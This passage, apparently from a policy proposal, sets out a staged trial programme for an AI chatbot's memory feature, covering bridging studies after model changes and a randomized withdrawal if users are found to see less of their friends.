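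The first four stages take about ten and a half months, or somewhat over a year with recruitment and analysis. The company will probably change the underlying model during that time. It should run a bridging study after each change, and repeat the large trial if the new model gives clearly different results. The programme's results would not justify turning memory on for teenagers, who would need trials of their own.

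If the surveys show after two years that people with the memory feature see noticeably less of their friends than the holdout group does, the regulator could order the company to switch it off overnight with a software update. Unless the danger is urgent, though, a recall order should give attached users notice and require the company to remove the feature from users in random order, so that researchers can find out whether people start seeing their friends again.
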